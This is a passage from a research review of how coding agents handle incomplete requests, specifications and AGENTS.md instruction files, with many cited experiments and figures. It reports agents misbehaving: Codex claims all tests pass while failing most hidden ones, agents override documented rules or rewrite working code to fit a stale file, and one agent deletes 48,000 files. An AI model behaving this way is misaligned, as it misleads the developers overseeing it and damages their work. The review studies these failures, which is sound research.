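They then built 64 tasks in which the project contains the evidence for every unstated requirement. Eight leading models' first-attempt success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received a partial instruction instead of a complete one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. The test is severe because the partial instruction never covered more than two of a task's five requirements. But in 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers read, the agent ran a check that displayed the problem and then didn't fix it. In another 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with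 one of its own.

Making the agent plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested. The agents tended to stop exploring too early and write a plan that covered only part of the task. Human review might not have caught this, because an owner who believes timed-out payments have failed would approve a plan to retry them.

### Listing assumptions for review

An agent can also make its own choices, write them down and let the developer object. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists the assumptions a model has made and links each one to the lines of code it affects. For example, a model asked for a login system may protect passwords with MD5, a weak method, and issue session tokens that never expire, although the request specified neither. If the developer changes MD5 to a stronger method, the tool rewrites only the lines that choice affects.

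Wu tested it on 180 ambiguous tasks with 676 assumptions annotated by GPT-4o. Two developers checked the annotations for 30 of the tasks, which left 109 verified assumptions. The best combination of open models found 82% of the annotated assumptions, and 81% of the assumptions it listed matched an annotation. But these figures count any two assumptions of the same kind as a match, such as two about error handling. The combined score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 by this standard and 0.66 when the description also had to identify the same decision. Only five of the 676 assumptions concerned security, where a hidden mistake could be most serious, and the models scored about 0.5 on those.

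A list of assumptions covers decisions the model made, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. But the tasks averaged nearly four assumptions for about 11 lines of code. At that rate a 1,000-line program would have some 350, and few developers would read them all, so the list would have to put the consequential ones first. The list also comes after the code, which is too late if the agent has already run something it can't undo.

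### Writing for an agent that may not ask

People who expect an agent to guess at missing details often try to spell everything out. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how this changes the way people delegate. They asked 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools to describe a project lasting several months twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version. The descriptions averaged 175 words for a colleague and 346 for an AI.

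Participants mostly explained the goal and why it mattered when they instructed a colleague. They added templates for the results, lists of approved sources and rules about when to stop and report when they instructed the AI. One told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Another feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would know to pick something simple. Several worried that the AI would "steamroll" ahead when it should have stopped to ask. They wanted an AI that questioned the goals and pushed back on unclear requests before it started.

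No AI carried out these assignments, so the study shows what experienced users believe an AI needs, and they may be wrong. A longer request might not have helped the shop owner, who could have written 346 words about the retry module without mentioning double charges.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the chance of guessing wrong (*p*), times the cost of redoing the work (*R*), exceeds the cost of asking (*q*):

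*p* × *R* > *q*

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer wants page buttons rather than endless scrolling, and switching would take 40 minutes. Guessing endless scrolling then wastes 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes on average. If a question takes five minutes of the developer's time, including the interruption, the agent should ask. If the chance of a wrong guess were below 12.5%, the agent should proceed without asking and mention its choice in the report.

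*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simpler rule, in which the agent rates how unclear the request is from 0 to 1 and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. This rule is easy to put in a prompt, but it uses the same threshold whether a wrong guess would mislabel a column or delete a database.

The difference matters most for actions that the agent can't reverse. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a folder contains only temporary files and a 1% chance that it holds the only copy of 100 hours of work. The expected loss from deleting it is one hour, so a question that takes five minutes is worth asking. It would still be worth asking if the risk were one in 1,000, because the expected loss would be six minutes. If nobody could recreate the files, *R* would be the value of what was lost, which might be high enough to justify asking every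 time.

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong. The agent that deleted 48,000 files apparently identified no risk to the live project. If it had asked whether to delete the old copy, the developer would presumably have agreed.

The rule also assumes that the user can answer. If the user had only a 40% chance of giving a useful answer about the page buttons, asking would save 4.8 minutes on average, so it would no longer be worth five minutes.

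The timing of a question also matters, because a late answer can't recover work already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In experiments, they withheld a piece of information and supplied it at different points in the work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. The figure fell to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through and 39% at seven tenths, about the same as when they never learned it. Information about which data to use was worth less at the start but lost its value more slowly.

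When agents could choose whether to ask clarifying questions on a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, too late to help much if the goal was unclear.

Asking about everything would be no better. If each question prevents a 5% risk of 40 minutes' extra work, ten questions would save 20 minutes on average but take 50. People may also start answering without thinking, and some developers in Tang and colleagues' study complained about agents that kept requesting confirmation. *ClarEval* (2026) argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. Trinh and colleagues' scoring penalizes irrelevant questions, so an agent that uncovers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, gets 14.5 out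 of 100.

Grouping questions saves the user time. If each interruption takes four minutes and each answer takes one, five separate questions take 25 minutes, while five asked together take nine. The agent could explore the project without changing anything, ask all its remaining questions at once, and interrupt later only if a mistake would be serious. But some later interruptions seem unavoidable. In the real freelance conversations that Li and colleagues analysed, on average 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later.

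## Whether written specifications and instruction files make agents more faithful

The answers to an agent's questions help with later work only if somebody writes them down. A specification can record the answers for one task, and an instruction file such as AGENTS.md can record those that apply to the whole project. Several research groups have tested whether such documents help by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without them. Most of these experiments count the tests the finished program passes, and only a few directly measure whether the agent follows instructions.

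### One agent to specify, another to build

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild an existing command-line program. The agent can read the documentation and run the program but can't see its code. Normally one agent explores the original and writes the new version at the same time. In SpecFirst, one agent only explores, trying empty inputs, faulty commands and unusual combinations of options, and records the results under six headings, including error patterns and edge cases. A second agent then writes the program from this specification and the documentation.

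| Model | Tests passed without a specification | Tests passed with one | Cost per program without | Cost per program with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 | $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 | $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 | $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 | $0.53 |

Chen and colleagues report gains of 6.9% to 21.3% relative to each model's starting score, or about three to seven percentage points. Costs rose by 48% to 130%. Specifications had a larger effect on how many programs were nearly complete. With a specification, 33 of GPT-5.5's 200 programs passed at least 90% of their tests, compared with 11 without one.

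A run without a specification shows how writing things down can help. Early on, while rebuilding gomplate, a program that fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 read a list of the function groups it would need. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left all six out, so 126 tests failed.

The benefit could also come from the extra exploration, even if nobody writes down the results. Chen and colleagues argue that a bigger budget wouldn't have helped the single agent, because it always stopped well before its limit. But they didn't test telling it to explore longer before coding. *Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) cites a study by Garg in which asking a model to reason first, without a specification, reproduced much of the gain on easy tasks. That fits Agarwal and colleagues' suggestion that people benefit from specifications mainly because drafting them requires thought.

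Chen and colleagues also examined 50 failed tests from runs with a specification. In 52% of them, the specification described the behaviour correctly and completely, but the second agent's code did something else. The specification was too imprecise in 26%, omitted the behaviour in 10% and was wrong in 4%. The rest were faults in the test environment. In the sceptics' arithmetic, these failures lowered *b*, the chance that the agent meets a good specification, more than *a*, the chance that the specification is good.

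SpecFirst had an unusual advantage on *a*, though, because the first agent could settle any question about the wanted behaviour by running the original program. A person who wants something new has no such program for the agent to run, and may not have decided, for example, what should happen with an empty input.

### Turning the specification into checks

If agents drift from a correct specification, running it as a set of checks might keep them closer to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESPEC*, tested this on FeatureBench, whose tasks ask an agent to add a feature to an existing project. Their method, CodeSpec, has the agent break the request into smaller requirements and trace which parts of the project each one involves. The agent then writes two specifications that a computer can run:

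- The architecture specification checks that the necessary parts exist, connect to each other and pass on the right data.
- The behaviour specification checks outputs, boundary cases and changes of state.

The agent edits the code until every check passes or it runs out of steps. To see what each specification contributed, Wang and colleagues removed them in turn on a set of 30 tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

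| Version | Tests passed | Tasks fully solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both specifications | 70.7% | 9 | $0.18 |
| Without architecture checks | 66.6% | 7 | $0.16 |
| Without behaviour checks | 64.0% | 6 | $0.13 |
| Without either | 62.6% | 7 | $0.09 |

The order is plausible, but each pass rate has a margin of error of five or six points, so 30 tasks are too few to establish which specification matters more. CodeSpec also did better in a larger comparison of 200 tasks, passing 49.9% of tests, while Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple agent without these specifications, passed 43.4%. It is less clear whether CodeSpec completes more tasks. It fully solved 28 of the 200 and Mini-SWE-Agent solved 25, but on a separate list of 100 tasks, CodeSpec fully solved only 17 and Mini-SWE-Agent solved 24.

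Wang and colleagues also compared CodeSpec with a version that kept the same design as ordinary text. The two did about equally well on short requests, but on requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, CodeSpec, the version with checks, passed 71.8% of tests and the text version passed 43.8%. This comparison used only some of the 30 tasks, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The result still fits SpecFirst's finding that agents depart from specifications they have read.

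The checks can only enforce the agent's own interpretation of the request, so CodeSpec is better evidence that checks make agents follow their plans than that they make agents do what a person intended.

### Do instruction files help agents finish tasks?

Far more developers use instruction files than either of these methods. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted each task once with the developers' file, once with a model-generated file, and once with no file. The agents also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real software issues, with and without a generated file.

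The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, which could also be chance. They raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. With either kind of file, agents ran more tests and read more of the project. Many files gave an overview of the project's folders, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

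Yet the agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Some of this difference may be because projects that mention uv are set up to use it. Still, the files' failure to help doesn't seem to be due to agents ignoring them.

The experiment's design left little for instruction files to add. A model had rewritten each task as a detailed description with its own specification section, so the agents never had to work from a vague request. The tests also checked what the program did, so an agent could obey or ignore a file's rule about the style of error messages without changing its score.

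Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 of 45 with one, while Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. The experiment was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. Khatri's analysis of the near misses, in which agents failed only a few tests, is more useful. In one, the agent should have renewed a login token before it expired, but it waited for a request to fail and then retried. A specification for that change could have asked for early renewal, but a general file about the project would be unlikely to mention it.

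A file did seem to help when it contained a fact that was slow to discover. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about a quarter faster. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex was no faster with the file. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md file took less time and wrote less output. The evidence that instruction files save effort is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they produce more working code.

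### Do agents do what the file says?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured obedience with a trivial rule that had no effect on whether the program worked. The file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, the agent never wrote the comment in 524 functions. With the file, it wrote the comment in 67.7% of functions. The instruction clearly changed the agent's behaviour, but the agent did not follow it reliably.

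McMillan then varied the file over 1,650 sessions. Compliance was between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and whether the rule came at the top, in the middle or at the end. Adding a second file that prohibited such comments also made no difference. The task mattered much more. The agent complied in 71.3% of functions when it built a new page and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing part of the program. It also complied less, on average, as it wrote more functions in a session, so rules in instruction files evidently do fade, though Wen and colleagues found that they fade less than rules in messages.

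Most of these figures come from Sonnet 4.6, an older model. Opus 4.7 complied in 82% of functions, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code, which may account for part of the improvement.

Dhuri's *Specification Before Generation* tested rules with more serious consequences. Five models wrote code for 50 tasks involving payments, dates, retried requests and access control, once from the task alone and once with a 267-word specification placed before it. The specification gave general requirements, such as not storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. Automatic checkers found 148 breaches of these requirements without the specification and 23 with it. Bandit, a security scanner that Dhuri did not help design, found 53 problems without the specification and 11 with it.

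The specification helped most with models that made more mistakes without it. Breaches fell from 44 to 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 12 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It made no difference on two tasks whose descriptions already drew attention to time zones. Dhuri didn't test an equally long text on another subject, so some of the effect may come from the models having more text to process. Each model also answered in a single step, without a project to explore or tests to run.

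Stating a task's limits in the prompt may also help. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot study by Qu and colleagues that used 76 pairs of harmless scenarios. In it, Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, never acted outside the request when the prompt ended by stating what was authorised and what was out of scope.

### A rule that clashed with the task

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Dhuri next put almost the same specification into an instruction file and gave it to four agents working on small projects with hidden tests. This time, the agents made none of the mistakes the checkers looked for, with or without the file, so the file had none to prevent.

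The file lowered Codex's pass rate on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex passed every test with a file of the same length that contained no such rules, so the content of the rules caused the drop.

Two of those rules conflicted on these tasks. One said to do exactly what the task asked and nothing more. The other said that any request a customer's software might send twice, such as a payment, must carry a unique key so that the program acts on it only once. The tasks didn't mention keys, and the other agents left them out. Codex required them and failed tests that Dhuri had written from the task alone. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones.

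Whether Codex was wrong is debatable, since a payments company that wrote the rule about keys might well want it to apply even when a task doesn't mention it. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps came from four projects, so Codex might not make the same choice every time. But the example shows that adding a sensible rule to a file can make the result worse if nobody has said whether the rule or the task takes priority.

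### When the instruction file contradicts the code

Conflicts also arise when the code changes and the instruction file doesn't. Suppose a team working in Python puts "Use print() for progress messages" in its instruction file, then switches to a logging system without removing the line. An agent that later adds a feature finds `print` in the instructions and logging everywhere in the code.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files conflicted with the code. They asked Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

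The agents often knew that the file conflicted with the code. Claude Code pointed this out in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. In one reply it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it changed working code to fit the outdated file, and these changes broke the project's original tests 17 times.

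Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code inserts the instruction file into the prompt with a preface that includes "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model sees the code only as tool output, and developers train models to rank tool output below instructions to defend against prompt injection. Here, that training leads the model to rank an old description of the code above the code itself.

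Xu and Wu reversed the ranking by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. They instructed the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, up from 4.2%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and all tests passed in all 160 runs.

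The result shows that the agents could follow the code once told to. It is weaker evidence for the explanation of why they had preferred the file, because agents might obey such a direct instruction whatever the reason for their preference.

The agents obeyed a written rule too literally, even when they had seen evidence that it no longer described the project. This is nearly the opposite of the failure in most benchmarks, and following instructions more strictly would not have helped. The agents needed to know which source had authority and whether that source was still current.

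The projects may not have settled the second question. Suppose another team decides to move from `print` to logging and updates the file before changing any code. An agent again finds that the file and the code disagree, but this time the file is right. Xu and Wu's sentence would make the agent keep writing `print`. They tested only cases in which they had defined the file as outdated, so the experiment can't show how often the sentence would do harm. A team could reduce the risk by dating its rules or marking the ones that the code doesn't follow yet.

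A bad written rule can be worse than no rule. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) found that, in 39 trials, agents followed the written standard on every contested decision, even when it required a worse practice, such as using floating-point arithmetic for money. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents chose the better practice 33% of the time without a written standard.

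### Outdated commands that agents work around

An outdated folder name causes an error because the folder no longer exists, but an outdated convention causes none, so nothing forces the agent to reconsider the convention. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied three real instruction lines with outdated folder names from public projects. One gave a command for running tests, another gave steps for adding a component, and the third gave the location of certain code. In each case, developers had moved the files, then edited the instruction file at least twice without correcting the line.

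The researchers put small bugs into the projects and had Claude Code, with Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, fix them. Across 732 runs, they left each line outdated, corrected it or removed it. The table shows how many runs used the old location.

| What the line described | Outdated line | Corrected line | Line removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
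| Location of code | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents used an outdated line when the task gave them a reason to. Every fix needed testing, so they nearly always tried the old test command. None of the bugs required the code that the third line described, and no agent looked for it. Some agents guessed the old folder from the project's structure when the second line was removed.

The agents fixed nearly every bug whichever version of the line they had. In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old location, the agent found the right one, usually after about two more steps. Sonnet averaged 5.8 steps with the correct test command and 7.8 with either the outdated command or none, so the correct command seems to have saved about two steps and the outdated one saved nothing. Haiku's results varied too much to show a difference.

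More worryingly, a test command that failed could appear to have succeeded. The outdated command found no tests and produced an error, but the agents had added a second command to shorten the output, and the computer reported only that the second command had worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix tested nothing. Sonnet went on to run the real tests, but a less persistent agent might have stopped there and reported success.

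No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested correcting it in any of the 732 runs, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the outdated location. The agents had a reason to leave the file alone, since they were asked to fix a bug and developers complain when agents make changes they didn't ask for. But a sentence in the report would have let the developer fix the line, without any unrequested change to the project. Otherwise, the next agent will run into the same missing folder. Correcting the line takes a minute, but if nobody does it, a team that runs 50 such sessions a day with Sonnet would waste about 100 steps daily.

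Some teams may prefer to enforce their rules automatically rather than rely on the agent to comply. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks that give the agent immediate feedback. It is meant for agents that overlook a rule, or that override one because the surrounding code does something else. Xu and Wu's agents mostly followed the rule over the surrounding code. If their projects had used such checks, the one for "Use print() for progress messages" would have rejected every correct use of logging, and an agent that sensibly followed the code would have had to replace logging with print().

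## Whether people can judge a specification better than code

An automatic check enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one, so somebody has to notice when a specification doesn't match what the user wants. Software can compare a program with its specification, but it can't compare the specification with the user's intent, which exists only in the user's head. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) argues that a tool can check whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula is equivalent to a request, because only the user knows which results the request should allow.

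Tests still depend on human judgment, because someone has to decide what output each test should expect, and that decision is another statement of intent. A specification therefore helps only if people can tell whether it is right, and it improves on reviewing code only if they can judge it more easily than the code. Specifications are usually shorter than programs, but one line of logic can be harder to read than a long loop.

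### Asking the user about examples

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft and two American universities, avoids the problem by asking users about examples instead of showing them a specification. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and a proposed output.
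3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined. In one version, a user who answers no also supplies the right output.
6. TiCoder discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks about another test.
7. When it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set limit, it returns the approved tests and the remaining programs.

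Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for "the shared elements from two lists". Here are three programs that a model might write, with what they return for three pairs of lists:

| Candidate | [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [1,2,2] and [2,3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] | [2] |
| B: keeps every number in the first list that is also in the second | [2,3] | [2,2] | [2,2] |
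| C: matches the numbers in pairs | [2,3] | [2,2] | [2] |

In Lahiri's example, TiCoder's first question is whether [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] should give [2,3], and the user says yes. All three candidates return [2,3], so the answer eliminates none of them. The second question is whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. The user says no, which eliminates B and C. A yes would have eliminated A, and the last pair of lists would then have separated B from C.

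TiCoder ranks the tests by dividing the size of the smaller group of candidates by the size of the larger. With only these three candidates, the first test scores 0/3 and the second scores 1/2, so the second question would come first. A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. In one case the top-ranked test used an empty list, for which the function had no defined result. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, but the right answer was "undefined", which eliminated none of them.

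The method can find an ambiguity only if the candidate programs differ. If every candidate keeps duplicates, for example, TiCoder will not ask about them. In the experiment by Haing and colleagues, Claude's programs for the same incomplete request were usually right or wrong together. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

### Fifteen programmers and three short tasks

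Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and used a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, one correct and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. The participants had to say which program was right, if any.

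| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Asks two yes-or-no questions first | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Asks for the right output in two tests first | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of question. Answering the questions correctly still left three or four programs to choose from, so the chance of picking the right one at random would have risen only from one in five to between one in four and one in three. The questions probably also helped people understand the task and gave them tests to run.

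Judging a proposed output was easier than supplying one. In the missing-number task, the assistant asked whether [1,2,4,6] should give 0, and everyone correctly said yes. When it asked for the output instead, half answered 3, forgetting that the count starts at 0. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program.

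The study is small and its tasks suit beginners. Current models would seldom get those tasks wrong, so the study is better evidence about people than about today's tools.

Larger tests used a simulated user who always knew the right answer. In Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues' *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, OpenAI's Codex model solved 48% of problems at the first attempt without questions, 70% after one question and 85% after up to five. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are upper limits. In the later study, using a test to filter programs worked better than including it in the prompt. GPT-4 solved 65% of one set of problems when its prompt included a correct test, and 76% when TiCoder asked one question and discarded the programs that contradicted the answer.

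### Scoring a specification with altered outputs

A set of approved examples can also be used to judge a more general specification. As Lahiri uses the terms, a sound specification accepts every correct result and a complete one rejects every incorrect result. (Usage varies: in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, a "sound" formula is one that admits only intended results.) Nobody can check all possible results, but Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, estimates both properties from a few tests:

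- For soundness, the specification must accept the correct output of every test.
- For completeness, a script alters each correct output, for instance by dropping a number from a list or inserting a random one. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

Neither estimate needs a finished program, so a team can use them before an agent writes any code.

Lahiri applied them to GPT-4's specification for shared elements, the one that experts had labelled "strong" although an empty list satisfies it. In Dafny, its first condition is:

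`forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

The arrow `==>` means "if … then", so any number in the result must be in both lists. A second condition forbids repeats. One test uses the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose shared elements are 4 and 5. The table shows how the specification treats some altered outputs before and after a repair that replaces `==>` with `<==>` ("if and only if").

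| Output | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5], correct | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [4,5,9] | rejects | rejects |
| [1,4,5] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,8,5] | rejects | rejects |

The original rejects three of these five altered outputs, for a score of 0.6, the same as Lahiri's tool gave it. The repaired version rejects all five because it also requires any number that appears in both lists to appear in the result.

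Lahiri's tool could process 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the experts' labels, but it found at least two more specifications labeled "strong" that were too weak. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so an answer of one million would usually pass.

The tool also rejected some good specifications because the tests were wrong. Someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. These estimates therefore depend on people getting the tests right, though a wrong cube is easier to spot than a wrong arrow in a specification. Three tests also cover few inputs, and random changes may not resemble the mistakes that programmers and models make.

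Even specifications that researchers use as answer keys contain errors. In *AuXSpec* (2026), one researcher compared 300 reference problems with their descriptions and counted an error only if a test case exposed it. This review and a later proof confirmed errors in 22 of the problems. The error rate was highest among the easy problems.

### How well programmers judge formal conditions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of reviewers than yes-or-no questions about examples. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and a postcondition written by a language model, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. A postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one right result.

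Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right. Neither programming experience nor experience with postconditions predicted accuracy.

The gap was again widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share. Of those who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the error. The incorrect postcondition required the result to repeat a shared number as many times as it appeared in the first list. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], it would require [1,1] and reject the right answer, [1]. I suspect that far more than 10% would have said no if asked, as in TiCoder, whether these two lists should give [1,1].

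Approval by such a reviewer is only weak evidence that a specification is correct. Suppose that 80% of an agent's specifications are correct, and that reviewers accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. About 85% of the specifications they approve would be correct, but so would about two thirds of those they reject. The sceptics assumed earlier that reviewers correct half of the faulty specifications, which is close to the 49% that reviewers reject here, but they left out the time reviewers would spend on correct ones.

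Real reviewers may do better, since they know their own project and can run examples. The study also used only single functions and postconditions written by older models. It didn't test whether the same people could find the same mistakes in code, so it can't show that specifications are harder to judge than code. It does undermine the assumption that specifications are easy to judge because they are short.

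Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud to find out how people reason. Conditions were easier to judge when people could match them clause by clause with the description. Those who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. People often worked through an example that would break the condition, but mostly to confirm a doubt they already had. A tool could supply such examples before the reviewer has any doubts.

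People can write a specification that doesn't express what they mean. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people formally specified how objects should be arranged, and most disagreed that the result captured their intent. Specifications that software inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as reference ones, but the ratings don't show whether the students would have noticed a mistake.

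### Whether people read what they approve

Most specifications for coding agents are in prose, which is easier to read than code but also easier to skim. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the plans that agents write before they start coding. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or skipped them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter".

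Skimming a plan can be sensible if the developer will check the result and can easily undo it. It is riskier when the plan replaces the code review. One interviewee barely read the finished code because they had "already" seen it in the plan. Even careful reading isn't always enough, because a plan may omit facts the reader doesn't know. One plan left out a network restriction that another team had documented in its own wiki, so it couldn't be carried out.

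Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that marks the plan's assumptions and the evidence for them, explains the main decisions, and lists acceptance criteria. Reviewers can comment on each part. In a trial, 16 developers, including students and researchers, reviewed one plan with Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
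|---|---|---|
| Average time for review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The layout thus led people to spend more time on what the program should do. They also became more ready to approve, and 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they scored no better on a quiz about the plan and the project, though the quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a real difference.

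The trial can't show whether reviewers caught more mistakes, because Felder and colleagues didn't plant any. Agents later carried out all 32 plans, and every program passed the tests of the requested behaviour, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. On tasks this clear, the benefit of review was in details the tests didn't cover. For example, one reviewer asked for deleted items to show how many days remain before permanent removal.

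Developers habitually approve agents' individual actions as well as their plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about actions that agents ask permission to take, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Among developers who knew of a past incident, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both their awareness of incidents and how freely they approve actions.

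Code review isn't a dependable alternative, though. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line reading can't keep up with the code agents produce, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. A person with 20 minutes might do better to read a two-page specification properly than to skim 3,000 lines of code, although the interviews suggest that many would skim the specification too.

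### Having a model explain or check the specification

Having a model explain formal conditions in English may not help people who misread them. Kaufman and colleagues tested this by adding comments to some of the postconditions, and the comments didn't improve accuracy. Incomplete comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones, and raised confidence compared with no comment. For example, a comment on the shared-elements condition might mention that the result is sorted but not that it has no repeats. A reader who relied on that comment would approve the condition without knowing that it also rules out repeats.

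A more careful method has one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request. A second model, or the user, then compares the two texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also turns the English back into logic. If the two formulas differ, at least one translation has changed the meaning, but the specification may be wrong even if they match. Suppose a user wants "remove duplicates" to drop repeated numbers entirely, but the model writes a formula that keeps one copy of each. Another model could translate this formula as "remove duplicates", and the first would then write the same formula again.

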